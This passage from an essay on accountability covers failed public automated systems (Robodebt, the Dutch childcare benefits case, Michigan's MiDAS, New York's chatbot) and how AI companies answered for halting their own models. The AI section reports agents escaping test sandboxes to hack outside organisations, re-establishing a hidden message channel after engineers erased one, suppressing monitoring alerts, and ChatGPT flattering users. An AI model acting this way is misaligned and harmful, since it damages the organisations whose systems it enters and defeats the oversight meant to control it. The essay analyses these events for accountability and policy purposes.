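A royal commission, an Australian public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later published thousands of documents about the scheme, many of which had never reached the claimants' lawyers. The documents supported a new claim for "misfeasance in public office", which requires proof that an official knew, or recklessly ignored the risk, that an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm. Two claimants sought to reopen the settlement on this basis, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the first sum.

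In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved the agreement in June and was much harsher than Murphy. He thought a court could easily have held the government liable for its officials' conduct, although proving what individual officials had in mind would have been harder. But the government again admitted no liability (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025).

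Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment:

| Type of claim | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fixed payment, where the government had collected money that was not owed | A$1,750 |
| Fixed payment, where it had not, but the person proves some other loss | A$1,000 |
| Assessed distress and inconvenience following a financial loss | Up to A$20,000 |
| Assessed psychiatric illness or other personal injury | Up to A$50,000 |
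| Assessed additional financial loss | No fixed cap |

The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a false debt contributed to the death. They had no claim under the earlier class action.

About 125,000 people registered for the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is a minority of the 433,000 who faced unlawful debts. Anyone who neither registered nor opted out gets nothing and can't sue separately over the same claims. Any leftover money returns to the government. Services Australia expects to make the fixed payments from October 2026 to March 2027 and to begin the assessed ones in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

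The refunds and two settlements for Australia's Robodebt scheme come to about A$1.34 billion, including the first settlement's legal costs. News reports often put the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reached this higher figure by including A$1.76 billion in debts that the government "cancelled and refunded". The government had never collected about A$1 billion of that, so cancelling it withdrew a false demand but returned no money.

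### Who answered for Robodebt

The royal commission began in August 2022, after voters had replaced the government that ran the scheme. It questioned former ministers and senior officials in public and reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and that officials had used dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis.

The commission also made findings about individuals, which Beach quoted at length. Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had approved a document that said averaging would need a change in the law. The proposal that then went to cabinet said no change was needed and did not mention averaging. The commission concluded that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask what had changed. It also found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information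 about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

The commission could not punish anyone itself. It referred people to other bodies, whose results were modest:

| Body | What it found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Public Service Commission, 2024 | 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times | Recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for four people, one of whom retired first |
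| National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 | Two of six people referred had engaged in serious corrupt conduct | No referral to prosecutors |

The public service inquiry named only two people, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, who had each run the human services department. The Australian Public Service Commission found that Campbell had caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate. It found that Leon had misrepresented the department's legal position to the Ombudsman in 2019. Neither could face a sanction because both had left the public service. If they seek work there within five years, they must disclose the findings when asked.

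Some former department heads argued that the existing law didn't allow anyone to investigate them, and Parliament had to change it before the inquiry could finish with their cases. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* records that the government urgently amended the law in August 2024. Until then, officials who left before a failure came to light had been in a better position than those who stayed.

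The anti-corruption commission at first refused to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024). It began an investigation in April 2025, led by a deputy commissioner because the head of the commission had a conflict of interest. The commission found that Wilson had misled the Ombudsman, and that Mark Withnell, a manager at the human services department, had misled officials preparing the 2015 proposal. It cleared Campbell, Morrison and two others of corruption. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission blamed departmental failings for Morrison not realising that the advice he received was misleading.

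The commission didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because important admissions they and others made during its investigation were not admissible in criminal proceedings. Inquiries like this one can usually force witnesses to answer, and in return the law limits how prosecutors can use the answers. That seems reasonable when the public badly needs an explanation, but getting a full account from someone can make it harder to convict them.

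In September 2025 Cassandra Goldie, who headed Australia's main welfare advocacy group, said the people who designed and authorised Robodebt had not been held accountable. Her claim is too strong under Bovens's definition, because several of them had to explain themselves to a body that could judge them, and the findings damaged their reputations. But if she meant that their penalties were slight compared with the harm, the later corruption findings only slightly weaken her point.

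### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether they qualified. For years it reclaimed the whole benefit because of small errors. A family that received €10,000 but couldn't prove it had paid a required €200 contribution might have to return all €10,000. Officials also treated many families as fraudsters and refused them ordinary repayment plans.

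Risk scoring helped decide which families faced this treatment. From about 2013 a self-learning model scored benefit applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores. For part of that time, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International criticised the use of this indicator and the fact that officials didn't know why the model had given someone a high score. About 270,000 people were on a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and many never knew it.

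Officials, however, not the model, demanded the money, under a strict reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court accepted until October 2019. Turning the model off earlier might have spread the checks more fairly, but it wouldn't have stopped the authority from reclaiming €10,000 over a €200 mistake. SyRI, the fraud-detection system that a Dutch court struck down in 2020, was a different program.

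The harm stopped in stages. The court abandoned the strict reading in 2019, and the authority took the blacklist offline in February 2020 and stopped using the scoring model around the same time. The first few hundred parents received compensation around the end of 2019. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, regardless of how much the parent had repaid.

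The flat payment got money to many families without long arguments over their individual losses, but people with larger losses still need further assessments. By 2025 almost 70,000 parents had applied and the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many were still waiting for a decision on their additional losses five years after the promise. The scheme has cost billions of euros, far more than the government first expected.

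Parliament did the most to get an explanation. A committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020, and its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also criticised parliament for passing harsh legislation and judges for upholding it. The case illustrates the problem of many hands, since legislators, judges, ministers and officials had each contributed to the outcome.

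The whole Dutch cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. This was a serious acknowledgement of responsibility, but an election was already due in March, and most ministers stayed on as caretakers. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won that election and led the next cabinet.

The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in 2022 over the blacklist. The findings matter more than the fines, because one part of the state paid another with taxpayers' money. Prosecutors had decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal case against the tax authority or its officials over the handling of the benefits.

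### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system for administering unemployment benefits, in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' and could treat a mismatch as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a worker's pay evenly over a period in which the worker had earned it unevenly.

The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding a job. If no satisfactory answer came within about ten days, the system could find the person guilty of fraud without an employee looking at the case. The person could then have to repay the alleged overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount. Someone who had supposedly received $1,000 too much could owe $5,000 plus interest. The state collected by taking wages and tax refunds.

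Michigan ended fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, while it faced a federal lawsuit and questions from federal officials. This was a constraint and not a shutdown, because MiDAS kept running and employees took over the fraud decisions. A first review of 22,427 automated findings showed that about 93% were wrong. The wider review that the agency finished in 2017 gave these results:

| How the agency had made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
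|---|---|---|
| By the system alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much human review helped. But a 44% error rate in accusations of fraud is terrible, and it supports the earlier evidence that adding a human reviewer leaves many mistakes uncorrected.

The agency returned about $21 million after these reviews, partly under an agreement that settled the federal suit. This came roughly two years after it had stopped the automated findings. The refunds didn't compensate people for other harm they had suffered in the meantime, such as losing a home or filing for bankruptcy.

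Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the state had seized, sued in September 2015 with other claimants, arguing that Michigan had taken their property without a fair process. The state first argued that they had sued too late, but Michigan's Supreme Court rejected that in 2019 because the time limit ran from the seizure of the money, not from the original fraud notice. In July 2022 the same court ruled four to three that people could sue the state for damages for this kind of constitutional violation. By then nobody seriously defended the fraud findings, but the claim would still have failed if one more justice had dissented.

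Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement three months later, and a judge approved it in January 2024. It covered about 3,000 people, for an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. The approval came more than eight years after the state ended the automated findings.

Michigan's auditors and legislators examined the system, which was wrong most of the time, but no inquiry questioned the people responsible as thoroughly as the Australian and Dutch ones did. The agency's director lost that post in early 2017 and moved to another state job. Claimants got compensation from the state through the courts, but the case settled before trial, so no judge had to decide which officials or contractors were to blame.

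### Sixty-one cancelled systems

These three cases are famous because the harm was enormous. *Automating Public Services* (2022), a report by Joanna Redden, Jessica Brand and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, covers a broader sample. It identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The systems were used in areas such as policing, welfare, child protection and education.

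Agencies cancelled automated systems for different reasons, often several at once. Some found that a system didn't work well enough to be worth its cost. Others gave up after lawsuits, critical journalism, official reviews or protests. A cancellation therefore doesn't show that an agency accepted a complaint about fairness, since the agency may only have decided that the predictions were poor.

The report found that too much of the work of seeking redress fell on the people the systems had harmed and the groups that supported them. They often had to discover that a system existed, find out how it worked, and fight for a remedy. The researchers wanted governments to publish more about their systems and assess each system's risks before using it.

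The sample can't show how often a cancellation leads to compensation because it includes only cancellations that became public. It probably overrepresents systems that attracted campaigners and journalists. If people harmed by those systems struggled to get redress, people harmed by programs that agencies quietly retired have presumably done worse, though nobody has counted them.

### New York's business chatbot

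New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was telling them to break the law. Its answers said landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers, employers could take a cut of workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in the city.

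Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online, arguing that a city has to try new technology in real use to fix its faults. Officials strengthened the warnings that its answers might be wrong. Those warnings could protect the city if a shop owner who had relied on the chatbot complained, but a tenant turned away by a landlord would never have seen them.

In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut the chatbot down. He called it functionally unusable and cited it as an example of waste while explaining how he would close the city's budget gap. The announcement was about saving money and offered nothing to people who had acted on the bad advice or suffered from it. It came almost two years after the first reports. By then, the officials who had launched the chatbot had left with the previous administration.

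The chatbot may have done little harm. Many users may have checked or ignored its answers, and an expensive inquiry into a tool few people relied on would be hard to justify. But for much less money, someone could have searched its stored conversations for the worst answers and contacted the users who received them.

### What the stop achieved by itself

In each case, some authority had to do more than stop the system before people got money or an explanation:

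| Result | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of new errors | The stop in 2019, after legal advice and during a test case | A new court interpretation, along with changes at the tax authority | An end to automated fraud findings, during a lawsuit |
| Money returned | A government decision in 2020, during a class action | A government scheme, under pressure from parliament | A review by the agency, partly required by a settlement |
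| Compensation beyond refunds | Two class action settlements, the larger one built on inquiry evidence | The same government scheme | A class action and two state Supreme Court rulings |
| Public explanation | Royal commission | Parliamentary committee | Auditors, legislators and litigation |
| Consequences for individuals | A few workplace sanctions and public findings | Resignations | The director's reassignment |

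The first row supports the case for stopping a harmful system quickly. If Australia had permanently ended income averaging in January 2017, hundreds of thousands of people might never have received a false debt, which would have helped them more than any later settlement could. Stopping also made refunds easier to justify, since a government can hardly keep money it collected by a method it has abandoned as unlawful.

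The effect of each lawsuit or inquiry is harder to determine. The Australian government might have refunded the debts without a class action, because its own lawyer had already told it that averaging was unlawful. The inquiry's effect on the second settlement is clearer. The claimants had accepted A$112 million when their lawyers lacked many of the relevant documents. After the inquiry published those documents, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

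That inquiry depended on an election, just as Michigan's compensation depended on one judge's vote. Neither outcome had much to do with how badly the system had failed or how completely the government had stopped it. The Dutch parliament acted without a change of government, which suggests that one isn't essential, but its members had spent years pressing ministers for documents.

Refunds were also possible because the benefits agencies had recorded whom they charged and how much they collected. New York has no such list of tenants whom landlords turned away or workers whose employers kept their tips.

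## Who answers when an AI company halts its own model?

A company that halts its own AI model usually decides alone when to stop it, what to publish and when to restart it. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies then explained much of what had happened and let outside researchers investigate. Authorities that could penalise them moved more slowly. California sued OpenAI in November, and at that point no court had ruled on whether the company had broken the law.

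### The flattering ChatGPT update

OpenAI had withdrawn a model the year before for a much milder fault. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the chatbot praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI began restoring the older version on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the mistake in two posts over the following week. The update had relied more on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because other test results looked good. OpenAI called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release in future.

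OpenAI explained itself promptly and admitted a bad decision. But it chose what its posts covered, and nobody could make it say who had overruled the testers. Legal responsibility would also have depended on facts the posts didn't discuss. A user who quit her job because ChatGPT called the idea brilliant would have had to prove that OpenAI owed her a duty of care and that the flattery caused her loss.

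By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over broader complaints about ChatGPT's manner, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states said the chatbot pretended to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. OpenAI has to answer those claims, whereas it chose to write the 2025 posts.

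### Tests that reached outside organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. AI agents got out and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had taken part. The breach prompted the AI Kill Switch Act.

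Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They found the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test, and reported no effect on other customers' material.

Other companies then disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic reported that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, and later added a fourth incident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Meta said one of its models had hacked another company after a "misconfiguration" gave it internet access, and Google made a similar disclosure. Common Dreams noted that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. None of the four AI companies said it had told a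 model to attack these outside targets.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's early attempts to deal with its agents didn't end the problem. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a September review of the events by an independent scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly set up. According to the panel, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. At one point they rebuilt an internal service that the agents were using to exchange messages, and they erased the messages. When testing restarted, the agents set up a new channel within days.

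After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI imposed wider halts. No government ordered them, unlike the June suspension of Anthropic's models.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| July | Use of its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Case by case, under new controls |
| August (announced on the 18th) | Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks, though its largest planned run stayed on hold |
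| 20 September to 1 October | One training run, then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | After OpenAI added further barriers to the internet |

The August pause had a second cause. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the company's highest risk category for cyberattacks. It also said that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays". These halts were therefore more than symbolic, although only OpenAI knows how much they cost.

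### A slow decision and a fast switch

The September pause began after another agent got limited internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the timings OpenAI reported. OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. An automatic cut-off had failed to trigger, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

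In August OpenAI had announced a stricter rule for its most serious alerts, which expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the rule covered this run, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. OpenAI gave the job to the safety, security and research teams jointly, so an outsider who wanted to know why the run continued wouldn't know whom to ask.

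OpenAI has since built a central system called the Control Room, which can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if the researcher who wrote the program included no way to stop it. This is an improvement, but on 20 September the delay came before anyone gave the order. OpenAI's monitors now also stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet, which addresses that delay more directly.

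OpenAI also changed what staff must show before work continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, calls for written safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

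A safety case can make a later explanation more precise. In its safety case for the September run, OpenAI assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. After the incident, the company could say that the first assumption had failed but that monitoring had detected the escape. But the people who judge the case work for the company or sit on its parent foundation's board. An internal advisory group "may" review the decisions, and a safety committee of the board oversees them. That committee could be a forum in Bovens's sense if it questions executives and can overrule them, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it meets these conditions.

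### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic found its incidents after the tests had ended, so it had no intrusion to halt. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, and on 30 July it reported three cases. In one, the model had stopped its own attack after identifying its surroundings as real. When Anthropic later reran that test from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so the company thinks the original stop may have been luck.

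An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. The company admitted a "failure of operational security", according to TechSpot.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thought the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting strong evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said.

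The correction reflects well on Anthropic, since the new account was less flattering to its models. The correction also shows why an early account from the company involved needs checking. Anthropic had published its first account quickly so that people would know about the incidents, and anyone who read nothing after July would have blamed only the test environment.

Outside scrutiny helped even before METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had reported anything. Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. It notified everyone affected, published the record of the incident that worried it most, and set new requirements for outside testing partners.

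### Who could question the companies

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR wide access to records and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, also published their own reports on the OpenAI breach.

On a generous reading, METR's investigation of Anthropic meets all seven of Bovens's elements. The agreement obliges the company to cooperate, METR can ask about its conduct and pass judgement, and bad publicity counts as a consequence. However, Anthropic chose METR and negotiated the terms, and METR can't fine the company, compensate a victim or keep a model switched off. Unlike a court's authority over a defendant, METR's authority also depends on Anthropic agreeing to an extension.

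Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say that with most AI laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything, and that a record of decisions isn't enough unless it can lead to correction, institutional change or a sanction. OpenAI corrected its systems, so it could claim to meet part of this test. But it decided for itself which corrections were enough, and the September escape happened after it announced the first set.

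The UN panel was independent of both companies, but it had no power to penalise them either. In its brief of 21 September, the panel called the OpenAI breach an early warning of one way people could lose control of AI. It concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. That conclusion concerns how well stopping works and does not address whether anyone at OpenAI should face consequences.

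The companies' openness helped the organisations whose systems the models entered, because an organisation that has been notified can secure its systems and decide whether to sue. OpenAI also apologised to Australia after disclosing that its models had entered a government system. An apology can be a form of reparation, but it doesn't pay for an investigation or restore lost data.

### Attorneys general and lawsuits

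American authorities began asking questions within weeks of the July breach. Fifteen states joined a coalition demanding more transparency from OpenAI, according to City & State PA (2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened a congressional investigation.

The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reported several legal actions that followed in the last week of September and the first days of October. Florida's attorney general asked a state court to block OpenAI temporarily from developing new models unless an outside group approved its safety measures. OpenAI was in the middle of its own pause that day and ended it three days later on its own judgement. If Florida wins, an outside body will have a say in such decisions. An FTC investigation also became public that week, and California announced it had subpoenaed the company.

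California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a considerable number of people. The state wants a court to order changes, take away profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

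According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. Not all of these were successful attacks, and some may have been too minor to publish. Even so, an authority with legal powers apparently learned of about three times as many cases as the public did. If a court counted each of the 80 as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements to customers separately. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its testing would probably matter more than the penalty.

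OpenAI's halts may help it resist such an order, because a court has less reason to forbid conduct that has already ended. The September escape weakens that defence. California cites the escape, saying it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its security.

### Does computer-crime law reach the company?

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, but its main offences require someone to act knowingly or intentionally. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies had intended the hacks. An agent may have deliberately pursued a break-in, he said, but prosecutors would struggle to attribute that intention to the company.

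Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks prosecutors have laws they can use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The 1986 Act may not be the best of them, because its offence of recklessly causing damage still requires that someone intentionally entered the computer. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes, which, by the four companies' own accounts, would exclude all of them.

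A lawsuit in California tests whether state law reaches further. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company had violated the state's computer-crime law. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the nonprofit as saying that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

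The nonprofit relies on AB 316, which stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. But the computer-crime law covers someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission or causes such access, so the nonprofit must still prove that OpenAI knew. It could argue that a company knows well enough what may happen if it runs agents built to attack computers after seeing signs that they can get out. That argument is stronger for September than for May. California's unfair competition law also requires private claimants to show that they lost money or property, which may be hard for the nonprofit because nobody entered its computers.

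Ordinary negligence law looks more promising for the organisations the models entered, because it doesn't require intent. They would have to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable care. Ryan Calo, a law professor, warned that this could be difficult when a model does something harmful for the first time, and that there could be "victims without perpetrators", a problem close to Matthias's responsibility gap. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar, replies in effect that a company can be responsible for a known kind of failure even if it couldn't predict the particular output. Once the July breach was public, no large AI company could easily say that an escape from a test was unforeseeable.

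Two commentators have compared AI companies to the owner of a tiger. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive, blamed the owner who puts no lock on the cage, so a good lock would be a defence. The New York Times editorial board, in DT Next's *Product liability*, wrote that it doesn't matter how carefully the owner guarded the tiger. This is strict liability, which American law already applies to activities such as storing toxic chemicals. Nelson's approach would require a court to examine how OpenAI designed and supervised its tests. A victim could be paid without that inquiry under strict liability, which would help the victim but might reveal less about what went wrong.

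### Would punishment discourage disclosure?

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that California appeared to be singling out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to its technical reports, outside reviews and stronger safeguards. His response supports a wider argument for leniency. If a company halts its models at great cost, reports what happened and is then sued over the report, its competitors may decide to say less.

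The worry has some basis, since Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and on the company's finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Evidence law can make the problem worse. In US federal courts, a claimant usually can't use a shutdown to prove fault, but may be able to use the company's published investigation. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to stop the model immediately and publish as little as possible.

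Critics reply that OpenAI wasn't especially open before anyone sued it over the intrusions. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials knew but didn't disclose it. OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The Common Dreams column argues that one serious prosecution would change the companies' behaviour almost overnight.

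The critics are more persuasive on disclosure. The absence of lawsuits in the spring didn't lead to openness about the wiki, but much more reporting followed the public pressure after July. Their case for criminal prosecution is weaker because it depends on an intention that nobody has yet shown. Penalizing an honestly reported accident could also do the damage that OpenAI's defenders fear.

A legal duty to report would reduce the conflict, because staying silent would also carry a risk. The framework OpenAI announced on 16 September could serve as a template. It lets any employee flag an incident, and an internal advisory group settles disagreements about what to publish. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. According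 to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI called the framework a first step towards common standards and said it wanted to develop firmer criteria with regulators and others. A regulator that enforced the deadlines could penalise a company for hiding an intrusion and be more lenient with one that stopped its model and reported promptly.

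## Can harm be put right without deciding who was responsible?

Much harm can be put right without deciding who was responsible. Investigators can find out why an aircraft crashed without blaming the pilot, and a public fund can pay an injured patient without ruling on whether a doctor was careless. But victims often want more than money, and the best-known schemes that don't assign blame still allow another body to judge misconduct.

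An invented case helps to compare the options. A hospital's emergency department used an automated tool to score arriving patients for urgency. The developer trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker people cost more. As a result, patients who had rarely seen a doctor got scores that were too low. The hospital's medical director approved the tool and chose the score below which patients had to wait. Nurses could override a score, but had about a minute per patient. Over three weeks, the tool delayed care for 50 people. A nurse who had accepted the scores of 30 of them noticed the pattern and reported it, and the hospital switched the tool off that afternoon.

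Forty of the patients recovered fully. The other ten have lasting injuries that will cost each of them 40,000. Doctors think that four of the ten would have recovered with prompt care, but nobody can tell which four.

### Investigating a crash without blaming anyone

OpenAI's defenders fear that punishing a company for an accident it reported honestly will make other companies disclose less. Aviation authorities have long had the same worry. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the standard for investigating air accidents. Its *Annex 13* (2024) makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation, which is not meant to apportion blame or liability. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the country where the accident happened runs the investigation. It should produce a preliminary report within 30 days,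 and ICAO encourages it to publish a final one within 12 months.

These limits apply only to safety investigators. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) says any proceedings about blame or liability must be separate from the safety investigation, so prosecutors and bereaved families could pursue Boeing over the 737 MAX while investigators looked for causes. US law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages.

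People seem to report more incidents when they don't fear punishment. Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 incident reports a year. After a 2001 law made reporting confidential and protected those who reported, they filed 980 in the first year. Many of these concerned minor events, so the increase shows more openness rather than more danger. It is harder to establish whether more reporting made flying safer, because although commercial aviation has become far safer since the 1970s, aircraft, training and navigation have also improved.

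A report can also blame someone without using the language of blame. The NTSB named the Uber driver's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and few readers would have taken that finding as neutral.

### Just culture in hospitals

Hospitals have borrowed an approach called "just culture" from aviation. In the version that the safety consultant David Marx popularised, managers console someone who makes a slip, coach someone who has drifted into a risky shortcut, and discipline someone who consciously disregards a serious risk. The response should not depend on how badly the patient was hurt.

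The nurse who accepted 30 wrong scores probably took a shortcut because he had only a minute for each patient. His manager should therefore examine the time limit as well as his conduct. If the medical director had ignored a written warning that the tool underrated some patients, she might belong in the last group. Under just culture, managers still judge individuals, but they must look at working conditions first.

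The University of Michigan's hospitals offer some evidence on how quickly harm can be put right. In the early 2000s they began to investigate injuries promptly, tell patients what had happened, and offer compensation where care had been unreasonable. Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared the years before and after the change and found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and the median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. The study covered one hospital system and had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in the state. The hospitals also still decided whether their care had been at fault, though they did so without waiting for a court.

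### Paying without proving fault

New Zealand goes further: since 1974 its Accident Compensation Corporation has paid for accidental injuries regardless of fault. It covers treatment and generally 80% of lost earnings, and in return the law bars injured people from suing for compensation. Since 2005 patients have not had to show that a clinician made an error. The scheme covers injuries from a failure to treat someone in time, so the ten patients would have a plausible claim. But it excludes injuries that result solely from a decision about allocating resources, and a triage score might come close to being such a decision.

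The corporation must decide even complicated claims within nine months. In the 1,452 American malpractice claims that David Studdert and colleagues examined, resolution came an average of five years after the injury, and legal and administrative costs added 54 cents to every dollar of compensation. New Zealand's scheme spends about a tenth of its budget on administration, but most of its claims are for simple injuries such as sprains, so the comparison overstates its efficiency.

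Claimants who don't have to prove fault may still have to prove causation. Each of the ten patients has a 40% chance of being one of the four whom the delay injured. Many courts require claimants to show that the delay more likely than not caused their injury, so all ten would lose, even though the delay caused losses of 160,000. A fund could instead pay each patient 40% of the 40,000 loss, or 16,000. That would overpay six people and underpay four, but the total would equal the losses the delay caused.

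The American fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose, already compensates people despite this sort of uncertainty. Hilbert (2026) notes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that roughly 60% of its awards come through settlements in which the government does not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury.

### Making everyone responsible by default

Compensation funds avoid the question of who was responsible. Luciano Floridi, who had argued with Sanders that programs can be accountable, proposes to answer it without looking for fault. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, deals with harms that many agents cause together through actions that are harmless in themselves. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and the two combine to hurt someone, neither of them meant the injury. A theory that requires intention will therefore find nobody responsible.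 His procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of people, groups and programs that caused it.
3. Treat every one of them as fully responsible by default, whatever they intended.
4. Correct the outcome, for example through new rules or incentives.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

He takes the idea from how engineers train a neural network, where an error in the output leads to adjustments throughout the network. An agent can escape the default by showing that it wasn't involved.

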